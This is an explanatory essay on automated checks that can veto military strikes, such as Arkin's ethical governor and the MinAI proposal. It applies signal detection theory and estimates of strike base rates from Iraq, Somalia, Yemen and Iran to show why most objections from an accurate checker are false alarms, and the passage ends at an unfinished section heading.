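# False alarms, low base rates and routine override in machine vetoes of military strikes

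## Machine vetoes of strikes and the four possible outcomes

A machine veto is an automated check that can block a planned military strike, or object to it, before anyone releases a weapon. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated one. In their scenario, an armed drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The fighters are inside the zone where the drone's orders allow it to attack, its sensors have identified them with confidence, and its control software issues the command to fire. Before the command reaches the weapons, a second program checks the situation against a list of prohibitions, finds one against attacking targets close to cultural property, and cancels the shot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, trace the scenario to an Associated Press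 report of September 2006 that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

If the drone had fired, it would have hit exactly the people it was aiming at. The objection was legal. A strike is unlawful if it breaks the laws of war, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the main tests: the attack must distinguish military objectives from civilians, the attacker must take feasible precautions first, and the attack must be proportionate, meaning roughly that the civilian harm the attacker expects is not excessive compared with the military gain.

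A mistaken strike hits something or someone other than what the attacker believes they are hitting. In 2015 US forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, believing it was a military target. The charity had reported the hospital's location, and the building was on the No Strike List, the military's register of places not to attack. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and similar attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition.

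A strike can be mistaken, unlawful, or both. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the parties to a conflict to take all feasible precautions to verify their targets. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, a legal commentary published by Völkerrechtsblog on the strike that hit an Iranian school in February 2026, centres on this duty. An attacker who neglects it and mistakenly hits a school has also acted unlawfully, but one who makes the same mistake after taking every feasible precaution may have broken no law. A sound strike is neither mistaken nor unlawful, though it may still kill civilians, since the law permits some incidental deaths.

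Most of the designs below are prototypes or proposals, but armed forces have begun to move in the same direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the Minab strike, though checking intelligence falls short of being able to stop a strike.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin called his checker the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, so every lethal command must pass through it. The governor takes in the proposed action, sensor data (with a degree of certainty for each possible target), intelligence from outside networks, and a set of constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions from the laws of war, which stay the same from mission to mission. Others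 come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and where a force may fire. These include prohibitions and obligations, such as a duty to engage enemy convoys.

The program first turns the data into short statements. In the cemetery these included "target within kill zone", "target discriminated" (that is, identified) and "target in proximity of a cultural landmark". Then it runs a sequence of tests:

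1. Is the certainty about the target above the threshold for that class of target? If not, the governor blocks the shot.
2. Does any prohibition apply? A single one is enough to block.
3. Does at least one obligation to fire apply? Without one the governor blocks the shot even if nothing forbids it, because Arkin wanted lethal force to be required by the mission and not just permissible.
4. Can some weapon, released from some position, destroy the target at an acceptable cost? The program searches the combinations, estimates deaths and structural damage for each, and compares the best with a table that allows more collateral damage for more important targets.

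At the end, the governor either lets the command through, perhaps with a different weapon or release point, or suppresses it and reports which constraint was responsible. In another of the group's simulations, the drone finds a convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejects a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital. It chooses another that its rules permit, which spares both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi.

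The governor's logic depends on the data that sensors and databases supply. If every source lists a school as a barracks, the statement "target is a school" never appears, and the prohibition on attacking schools is not triggered. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate identification of targets in war was a major assumption of the work, and they tested the governor only in simulation, with hypothetical weapon data. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method for characterizing how legally and ethically ready an autonomous weapon is.

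Arkin and colleagues also worked out how a human could overrule the governor. The governor enables or disables the weapons by setting a variable, permission to fire, to true or false, and an override flips it. The operator can stop a shot alone and at once by flipping the variable to false from the console, as with an emergency stop button. Flipping it to true, which allows a shot the governor has vetoed, takes coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must look at each prohibition the shot would violate, with an explanation, and check them off one by one. The system then notifies higher authorities and sends a record to lawyers inside the US military and at international bodies. Even with these safeguards, Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system "can only err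 on the side of not firing".

Arkin and colleagues take their case for having an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that a soldier or statesman facing imminent catastrophe may have no choice but to break the rules of war, and must then bear the guilt. That is very different from the ordinary situation, in which an operator thinks the governor is wrong. They mention machine error as a reason for stopping a shot, but when they discuss forcing one, they write about necessity and possible atrocities. So a commander who meets a false alarm in this design has to use a procedure meant for people who are knowingly breaking the law.

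### MinAI, a weapon with a short list

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz thought the governor attempted too much. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), they argued that reasoning about everything ethically permissible, including proportionality, is prone to difficulty, and that complex moral logic can introduce fatal errors of its own. They proposed "MinAI" (minimally-just AI), a weapon that recognizes a short list of protected things and does not strike them.

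Humans choose the target, and the weapon receives the target data from outside. The weapon then uses its own sensors to check the area it is about to hit for protected symbols such as the Red Cross, signs of surrender, and people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight because of wounds or capture. Engineers can also load the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into the weapon in advance. If the weapon detects something protected that the planners did not expect, it abandons the order, follows a failsafe instruction and logs the event. Otherwise the strike goes ahead.

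The weapon vetoes a strike only over something the planners "did not expect". If they already know about a red cross on a roof and have concluded that the enemy painted it there as a ruse, the weapon does not veto the strike. Humans therefore make the final decision about known objects, but they have to make it before the weapon is launched. Galliott and Scholz describe no way for an operator to overrule the weapon afterwards.

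An enemy could deceive the machine into a false alarm by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid, and that planners can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Someone could also alter a genuine symbol so that the machine fails to recognize it. On this risk, Galliott and Scholz cite two experiments with altered road signs. In one, an image classifier mistook every altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In the other, a system that located the sign in the scene before classifying it got every one right. They consider the second experiment closer to real conditions but grant that the matter needs more research. Sensor limits may be as serious a problem as deception. Devitt and colleagues point out that human pilots may not be able to pick out a colored marking through an infrared sensor, and a weapon that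 homes in on heat would presumably have the same trouble.

### From eight cases to four outcomes

Scholz, Kate Devitt, Timo Schless and Larry Lewis later set out the possible errors of such a weapon. Their appendix lists eight cases, based on whether the object is really protected, whether the operator perceives it as protected, and whether the machine does. The first four columns below follow their table, and the last restates each case in terms of a veto.

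| Truth | Operator perceives | Machine perceives | Resulting state | Outcome for the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Correct protection | No strike to check |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Correct protection | No strike to check |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Correct protection | Hit |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protection fail | Miss |
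| Not protected | Protected | Protected | False protection | No strike to check |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | False protection | No strike to check |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | False protection | False alarm |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Unprotected | Correct pass |

In four of the eight cases, the operator believes the object is protected and never orders the strike. In the other four, the operator wants to strike, and only the machine's perception can change the result. If the strike is bad, a veto is a hit and letting it through is a miss. If the strike is sound, a veto is a false alarm and letting it through is a correct pass.

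Devitt and colleagues call the machine a safety net because it takes nothing away from what a careful human would do and sometimes catches a human mistake. They weigh these hits against false alarms, each of which calls off a legitimate attack. They expect natural errors of this sort to be infrequent but give no figure.

Their table covers only protected objects. A grossly disproportionate attack on a real ammunition store would fall in the bottom row as a correct pass, although it is unlawful. Arkin's governor tests for disproportionate attacks, but MinAI does not. To cover vetoes in general, the table would have to replace "protected" with "mistaken or unlawful". It also has no column for what the operator does after the machine objects. The machine's prohibition is treated as final, even though they write elsewhere in the paper that human judgment can override AI recommendations. If the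 operator can override the machine, hits and false alarms each have two possible outcomes. An overridden hit ends as badly as a miss, and an overridden false alarm ends like a correct pass, with some delay.

### Evidence, sensitivity and the threshold

A checker can judge a strike only from evidence, and the evidence about a bad strike can look much like the evidence about a sound one. Signal detection theory describes this kind of judgment. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as spotting a faint radar echo in noise.

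In a simple model, the checker combines all its information into one score, where higher means more suspicious. Sound strikes score 0 on average and bad strikes score 2. Scores vary within each group; among sound strikes, for example, a real barracks beside a playground will score higher than one in a desert. Each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, and a score of 1 is as typical of a bad strike as of a sound one.

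The checker's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Here d′ is 2. The threshold is the score above which the checker objects. The hit rate is the share of bad strikes that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound strikes that do.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
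| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |

Every row describes the same checker at a different threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate but also the false-alarm rate, and only a larger d′ can improve one without worsening the other. If better sensors raised d′ to 3, a threshold of 2 would still produce a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but the hit rate would climb from 50% to 84%.

An evaluator can calculate d′ from the two rates with the formula d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the second row, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1, so d′ is about 2. A high hit rate alone is poor evidence of a good checker, because a program that objected to every strike would have a hit rate of 100%. The share of objections that are right, called the predictive value, depends on how common bad strikes are as well as on the two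 rates, so a false-alarm rate of 2.3% does not mean that 2.3% of objections are wrong.

Both designs have thresholds. MinAI's would be the confidence at which the image recognizer labels a shape as a red cross, and raising it would make MinAI block fewer strikes. The governor's is the certainty required before a target counts as identified, and raising it makes the governor block more strikes, good and bad. The governor also has a long list of prohibitions, any one of which can block a strike. If twenty prohibitions each misfired on 1% of sound strikes, independently of one another, together they would block about 18% of sound strikes. This favors a short list, although a short list also misses every kind of bad strike that is not on it.

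Sensitivity also depends on the kind of error. A checker with its own camera may be good at detecting a red cross. But a checker that reads only the targeting database cannot distinguish a real barracks from a school listed there as a barracks, so its d′ for such errors is close to zero wherever the threshold is set.

### Warnings, soft stops and hard stops

A checker's designers choose both how often it objects and what an objection does to the strike. Designers of hospital prescribing software have useful terms for the second choice. A warning gives the user information, which they can ignore, but doesn't halt the action, so there is nothing to override. A soft stop halts the action until the user overrides it on the spot, perhaps by giving a reason. A hard stop halts the action and the user can't override it, though someone with more authority may be able to lift it.

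The governor can take more than one of these forms. Arkin and colleagues suggest that when a human controls the weapon directly, the first pull of the trigger should list apparent violations and the second should fire, which makes it a soft stop. The two-person override is a hard stop for an operator acting alone and a laborious soft stop for the operator and superior together. If the designers leave the override out, nobody in the field can lift the block. MinAI, as Galliott and Scholz present it, is also a hard stop.

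Blycha and colleagues propose a recent design, an "interlock", that mixes the types by rule. It tests each act of an AI system against coded legal instruments and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a responsible person, or forward to another control system. For a weapon, the instruments would include the rules of engagement and the mission plan, and the interlock would either deny an attack outside them or escalate it to an identified commander. A machine-learning component may make a verdict stricter but can never change a deny to an allow. The people who write the instruments therefore decide in advance which objections a commander may settle.

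The hospital strikes are an obvious argument for hard stops, because the attacks happened even though a list forbade them. But the 2015 strike in Afghanistan also shows the danger of hard stops. Devitt and colleagues note that it was a short-notice operation in defense of forces on the ground. A working hard stop would have saved the hospital, but if one wrongly blocked a sound request of the same kind, soldiers would be left under fire without support and no one present could correct the error.

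## How often strikes are mistaken or unlawful

A hard stop that saves one hospital may be worth wrongly refusing one request for support, but perhaps not two hundred. The number of wrong refusals for each hospital saved depends heavily on the base rate, the share of strikes submitted to the checker that are mistaken or unlawful. Nobody has measured this rate directly, and the closest figures range from well under 1% to about 20%. People who worry about false alarms usually assume it is low.

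### Harmful, mistaken and unlawful strikes

Most published figures count strikes that harmed civilians, not strikes that were mistaken or unlawful. A strike that hits a real command post and kills a passer-by may be neither mistaken nor unlawful. Casualty counts also leave out mistaken strikes that hurt no one, such as the bombing of an empty house wrongly thought to hold weapons.

To identify a mistaken strike, an investigator has to know both what the attacker believed and what was really there. The attacker's files record what it believed, and neighbors can often say what was there, but few investigators have access to both the files and the neighbors.

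There is no agreed count of unlawful strikes. Whether a strike was proportionate depends on what the commander expected beforehand, which is usually secret, and on how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, which the law does not quantify. The force that holds the records usually also judges the case. In April 2018 a US strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child, so a monitor's records count it as harmful. The Pentagon's investigation, which The Intercept (2023) published, acknowledged both deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures.

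Outside critics also disagree among themselves. In April 2025 the United States bombed Ras Isa, a port in Yemen, and later accepted that it had killed 80 civilians there. Airwars is a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. Its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch, which called the attack an "apparent war crime", and Airwars' director, who called it a "monumental mistake". But US Central Command had announced at the time that it was attacking the port to cut off fuel to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. It hit its intended target, so the strike was not mistaken. Whether it was unlawful depends on how the value of cutting off the fuel compares with the lives of the port's staff, which the death toll alone can't settle.

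### The official count and the ground survey in Iraq

The best evidence comes from the US-led coalition's air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq. For *The Uncounted*, a New York Times investigation, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017) visited all 103 sites hit by airstrikes under ISIS rule in three areas near Mosul: the small town of Shura, the larger town of Qaiyara and a dense city neighborhood called Aden. They used satellite images to find destroyed buildings and excluded those wrecked by demolition or ground fighting. They interviewed hundreds of people, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of ISIS, and checked each reported death with local officials. They also obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on as suspected ISIS sites.

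In PBS News Hour's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*, Khan said that 20 of the 103 strikes had caused civilian casualties. The Iraqi air force had carried out some of the 103, so she and Gopal asked US Air Force analysts to compare the sites with the coalition's log. Thirty were within 50 meters of a logged strike, and six of those strikes had killed civilians. When Khan and Gopal widened the limit to 600 meters, 65 strikes matched, and 15 of those had killed civilians. By either measure, about one in five had killed a civilian.

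According to the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq killed civilians, or one in 157. The rate of one in five found by Khan and Gopal's survey is about 31 times as high. The official rate covers the whole country, presumably including many strikes far from any home, while the survey covered only places where people lived. That difference may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. In Airwars' interview *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths that she and Gopal found in the surveyed areas.

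The survey covered only 103 strikes, 20 of which killed civilians. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of strikes that killed civilians would be 13% to 28%. The true uncertainty is larger because the strikes cluster in three places. In downtown Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, compared with about 7 of 63 in Shura and Aden together. Most civilians had left Shura before most of the bombs fell, so the harm rate depends partly on how many civilians were present, which has little to do with whether the attacker chose the right target.

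Khan and Gopal think they undercounted. Their sample leaves out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians, and every strike after December 2016, when the coalition let more ground commanders call in aircraft. Intelligence was also probably better in the surveyed area than in other provinces, because a large local tribe had long supplied US forces with informants. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the coalition, argued shortly before the survey came out that critics inflate the toll by relying on scant information from questionable sources. That is a fair worry about counts that monitors assemble from abroad, but it applies much less to Khan and Gopal's survey, which was done door to door, something the coalition did not routinely do.

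About a third of the deadly strikes had an ISIS target nearby, but Khan and Gopal could find none near about half of them. This suggests a base rate of roughly ten mistaken strikes in 103, with an interval of about 5% to 17%. That figure may be too high, because fighters might have used a house and left no trace. It may also be too low, because Khan and Gopal looked for the reasons only behind deadly strikes, so the figure leaves out mistaken strikes on empty buildings.

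### Human error and the Lavender figure

Larry Lewis, a military analyst, examined what had gone wrong in strikes already known to have harmed civilians. Devitt and colleagues, who include Lewis, report that an analysis of over 2,000 such incidents traced the vast majority to human error. The attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. In a minority of cases, they had knowingly accepted the civilian deaths in exchange for a military gain. The militaries involved put every strike through legal and policy review.

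Because the analysis starts from harmful incidents, it can't give a rate per strike. It also counts a strike as an error when attackers hit the right target but overlook a family next door. Such a strike may be unlawful even though it isn't mistaken, and a checker that looks for civilians might catch it.

The best-known error rate for an AI targeting system is about 10%. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program correctly identified whether someone was affiliated with Hamas about 90% of the time. The army then authorized its wide use, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing. The Israeli military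 denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Abraham's figure is the share of names that were wrong, and the army did not strike every name. The figure also depends on how loosely the officers defined affiliation. A strike on the right man could still hit a house he had left, or kill an unlawful number of his neighbors. But if a name received only 20 seconds of vetting, close to a tenth of the strikes reaching a later checker would have been aimed at the wrong person.

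### US operations in Somalia, Yemen and Iran

Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI for tasks such as picking out people and vehicles in drone video, reached Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum count of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The share of strikes that killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

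Much of the increase in deaths comes from there being more strikes. The rise in the rate is based on about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and somewhat over 30 in the second, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in four. The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Shabibi grants that nobody can isolate AI's effect, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. His narrower conclusion, that the record contains no evidence that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, is better supported.

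In Yemen in 2025, the United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes on Houthi targets in seven weeks. Airwars documented at least 30 incidents in which civilians died. In its annual report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted three, all of which Airwars had referred to it. The deaths in those three incidents total 153, the same figure as in CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That figure excludes people killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. An incident can include several strikes, as the attack on Ras Isa did, so dividing incidents by strikes somewhat understates the share of strikes that harmed civilians.

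The figures for Iran in 2026 are the hardest to use. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a joint brief by the monitoring group Human Rights Activists in Iran and two other organizations, gives Airwars' count of at least 130 incidents of civilian harm between February 28 and March 23. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of 13,500 US strikes. The ratio is about 1%, but only the incident count includes Israeli strikes, and the two figures may not cover the same weeks. The incident count is also a minimum, made while Iran was under an internet blackout.

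A second count from the same war, in HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* (2026), covers 6,324 incidents that HRA recorded up to April 8. Of these, 77% involved civilian harm or damage to civilian objects, which could include a broken window in an apartment block. HRA warns that its data are not comprehensive, and people are probably more likely to report a bomb in their street than one on a missile site in the desert.

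| Campaign and source | What the source counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, coalition | 89 strikes that killed civilians | 14,000+ strikes | 0.6% |
| Iraq, three areas, Khan and Gopal | 20 strikes with civilian casualties | 103 strikes | 19% |
| The same survey | about 10 of those, with no discernible target | 103 strikes | 10% |
| Somalia before Maven, Shabibi | strikes that killed or injured civilians | 64 strikes | about 14% |
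| Somalia after Maven, Shabibi | strikes that killed or injured civilians | 153 strikes | over 20% |
| Yemen 2025, Pentagon | 3 incidents with civilian deaths | 1,000+ strikes | 0.3% |
| Yemen 2025, Airwars | 30 incidents with civilian deaths | 1,000+ strikes | 3% |
| Iran 2026, Airwars | 130 incidents of civilian harm | 13,500 US strikes | 1% |
| Iran 2026, HRANA | incidents with harm or civilian damage | 6,324 incidents | 77% |

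Only the third row tries to count mistaken strikes, and no row counts unlawful ones.

### What moves the base rate

The figures in the table cover only strikes that went ahead after whatever review the attackers carried out, whereas the base rate is the share of mistaken or unlawful strikes among those submitted to the checker. That rate will be higher if the checker runs before lawyers and analysts review the proposals than if it runs afterwards, because their review would remove some of the bad strikes. But the bad strikes that remain after review will be ones that several careful people thought were sound, and the checker will probably approve them too unless it has evidence of its own.

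Loosening human review makes mistaken or unlawful strikes more common. Gopal said that after the coalition widened the authority to call in strikes in December 2016, the number of civilian-harm cases he and Khan documented in eastern Mosul changed within 15 days "like night and day". He acknowledged that the battle was changing at the same time. Citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's program for reducing civilian harm, lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

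Time pressure matters for similar reasons. Devitt and colleagues note that most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on Yemeni hospitals were arranged at short notice, when planners have little chance to consult a no-strike list. In a fast campaign, planners arrange more of their strikes this way. On March 9, 2026 alone, HRA recorded almost 400 strikes across Iran and at least 252 civilian deaths.

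Planned strikes can also be mistaken. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighboring houses in Mosul and killed the wife, daughter, brother and nephew of Basim Razzo, an account manager at a telecommunications company. The coalition had planned the strike, filmed the houses from drones and classified them as an ISIS headquarters. An intelligence officer told Khan that this classification must meet one of the highest standards of evidence. The footage had shown no women or children, but Khan pointed out that many women did not leave their homes under ISIS, so a family house and a headquarters could look much the same from above.

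Mistakes caused by old information follow a different pattern. Near Qaiyara, an informant saw an ISIS mortar under some trees and passed on the coordinates. ISIS had moved the mortar by the time the coalition struck, and the strike killed a family sleeping nearby. That error affected one target, but an outdated database can put many wrong targets on the list at once. The base rate of mistaken strikes may therefore be high in the first days of a campaign, when planners work through lists that have sat unused for years. The school in Minab, which US forces probably hit on the opening day of the war because of outdated intelligence, would fit that pattern.

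All of this assumes that a command is trying to obey the law, and some are not. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities on purpose. In other cases, the lawfulness of a whole campaign is disputed. The US government maintains that its strikes on boats are part of an armed conflict with drug cartels, while the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in 2025 that they violate international law. A legal question like this can change the base rate of unlawful strikes much more than any improvement in intelligence, because nearly all the strikes in that campaign are unlawful if Türk is right and perhaps few are if the government is right.

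### Why a military that investigates little sees a low rate

A harmful strike enters the official record only if someone notices the harm and reports it to the military, staff match the report to a strike in their log, and an assessor finds it credible. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, one harmful strike in sixteen would reach the record, and a true rate of 10% would appear as 0.6%, about the rate the coalition reported in Iraq.

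Khan and Gopal found failures at most of these steps. Crews and analysts judge the results from the air, and few survivors can reach them. The log placed the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant 600 meters away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. When an attack on an electrical substation killed at least 18 people, the coalition found "insufficient evidence" of harm to civilians, while videos of wounded children were on YouTube. An internal assessment found the report in Razzo's case credible within six weeks, but the coalition left his family out of its public total for more than a year, which a spokesman called an administrative oversight. Four years later, The New York Times analyzed the Pentagon's files and found that the military had dismissed many other allegations with little evaluation.

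A low official figure can therefore mean few bad strikes or few investigations. US Africa Command once said that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command logged seven reports of harm in the first half of 2019 alone. According to Dave DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), the command stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders can no longer make that comparison.

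Poor records would also distort any test of a machine veto. Of the 30 strikes that Air Force analysts agreed were probably the coalition's, six had killed civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of the deaths. If a checker had objected to all six and commanders had overridden it, the official record would have shown six false alarms. Tuning the checker against that record would make it less likely to object to later strikes.

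### A range for calculation

Reasonable values for the base rate are 0.5% at the low end, 5% in the middle and 20% at the high end.

The low value of 0.5% roughly follows official records, falling between the Pentagon's 0.3% for Yemen and the coalition's 0.6% for Iraq. Those figures are rates of harm, and the coalition describes most of the cases it accepts as unavoidable accidents, so by its account the share of bad strikes would be even smaller. But official records also omit mistaken strikes that hurt nobody, and 0.5% allows for a few of them.

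The 5% figure is a judgment, since no study supports an exact number. It is higher than the 3% that Airwars' count for Yemen implies, because remote monitors miss cases. It is at the bottom of the interval for strikes with no discernible target in Iraq, because that survey covered only inhabited places, while a national campaign also hits radar sites and missile launchers, which are harder to mistake for a home.

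The high value, 20%, fits a fast campaign in towns under loose rules. It doubles the survey's one in ten to allow for mistaken strikes that killed nobody and for disproportionate attacks on real targets. If only 0.5% of strikes are mistaken or unlawful, most of even a good checker's objections will be wrong, whereas at 20% most could be right. A command that orders unlawful strikes as policy falls outside this range, and its base rate could approach 100%.

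## Why most objections from an accurate checker are false alarms

Suppose a command submits 10,000 strikes to a checker with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the low base rate of 0.5%, 50 of the strikes are mistaken or unlawful and 9,950 are sound. The checker objects to 45 of the bad strikes and about 498 of the sound ones. Only 45 of its 543 objections are right, a predictive value of about 8%. About eleven of every twelve objections are therefore false alarms, even though the checker classifies 95% of the strikes correctly.

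The same calculation works for any rates. Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The checker rightly objects to a share pH of all strikes and wrongly objects to a share (1 − p)F. The predictive value, which statisticians abbreviate to PPV, is therefore

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

With H at 90% and F at 5%, 10,000 strikes would produce these results:

| Base rate | Bad strikes | Hits | False alarms | Predictive value |
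|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The last three rows use the low, middle and high estimates from strike records and surveys. The first row's base rate of 0.1% might apply if lawyers and analysts had removed most of the bad strikes before the checker ran. From the first row to the last, the number of hits rises 200-fold. The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all strikes are sound in the first three rows and most are in the last.

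Even at a low base rate, an objection is very informative, because it multiplies the odds that a strike is bad by H/F, which here is 18. At a base rate of 0.5%, those odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 18 to 199, or about 1 to 11, after an objection. A strike that passes has about one chance in 1,900 of being bad, compared with one in 200 before the check.

People tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate such chances, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

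### From psychological tests to computer break-ins

Clinical psychologists faced this problem when they used questionnaires to classify patients and predict how they would fare. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than always predicting the more common outcome. The strike checker fails this standard when only 0.5% of strikes are unsound. It judges 95% of strikes correctly, while an officer who approved every strike without reading the file would be correct 99.5% of the time. But this comparison counts bombing a school as no worse than delaying a sound strike by ten minutes.

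In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, the psychologist John Swets (1992) considered how to take the difference between errors into account when somebody has to turn evidence that is a matter of degree into a yes-or-no diagnosis. A later review, *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), includes an extreme example of a low base rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration had considered a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same false-alarm rate as the strike checker's. By one estimate, it would have raised 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

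Collision-warning systems in cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that developers had already built sensitive warning systems with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. Even so, only a small proportion of the warnings would be true, because collisions are so rare.

Axelsson applied the argument to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Missing some break-ins would reduce this share far less.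 If the detector kept the stricter false-alarm rate but caught only 70% of break-ins, the share of alarms that were right would fall from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a system's performance.

Strikes are an easier case than log records, since even a base rate of 0.5% is 250 times the rate for log records. A strike checker can therefore tolerate a much higher false alarm rate than an intrusion detector can, but the rate must still be low.

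### The sensitivity a credible veto needs

Suppose a command wants at least half of the objections to be right. One half is just a convenient target, and Axelsson, drawing on studies of plant operators, thought most people would already have lost faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. At that threshold, hits equal false alarms, so pH = (1 − p)F. If p is 0.5% and H is 90%, F must be 0.45%. The checker can therefore object to at most about one sound strike in 220, down from one in 20.

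The original checker's sensitivity, d′, is z(90%) − z(5%) = 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. The better one needs a d′ of 1.28 + 2.61, or about 3.9. The designers would have to find evidence that separates bad strikes from sound ones by another standard deviation. At a base rate of 0.1%, the required d′ is about 4.4. At a base rate of 5%, the original checker is nearly good enough.

A d′ of 2.9 is already high. Another common measure of accuracy is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen sound one, which is 50% for guessing. Under the bell-curve model, a d′ of 2.9 corresponds to about 98% and a d′ of 3.9 to 99.7%. Swets and colleagues report 97% for the better two of three HIV blood tests evaluated in 1987, and 87% for general radiologists who read mammograms with the help of a statistical model. A blood test looks for one virus in a prepared sample.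 A strike checker has to judge buildings and people from whatever sensors and files are available, and an opponent may be trying to mislead it, so a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate are generous assumptions.

Designers could also reach a predictive value of one half by raising the original checker's threshold. Its false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.28%, but its hit rate would fall to 56%. In 10,000 strikes at the low base rate, it would correctly flag 28 bad strikes, raise 28 false alarms, and miss 22 bad strikes, up from 5 at the original threshold. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is.

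### When an objection that is probably wrong is worth heeding

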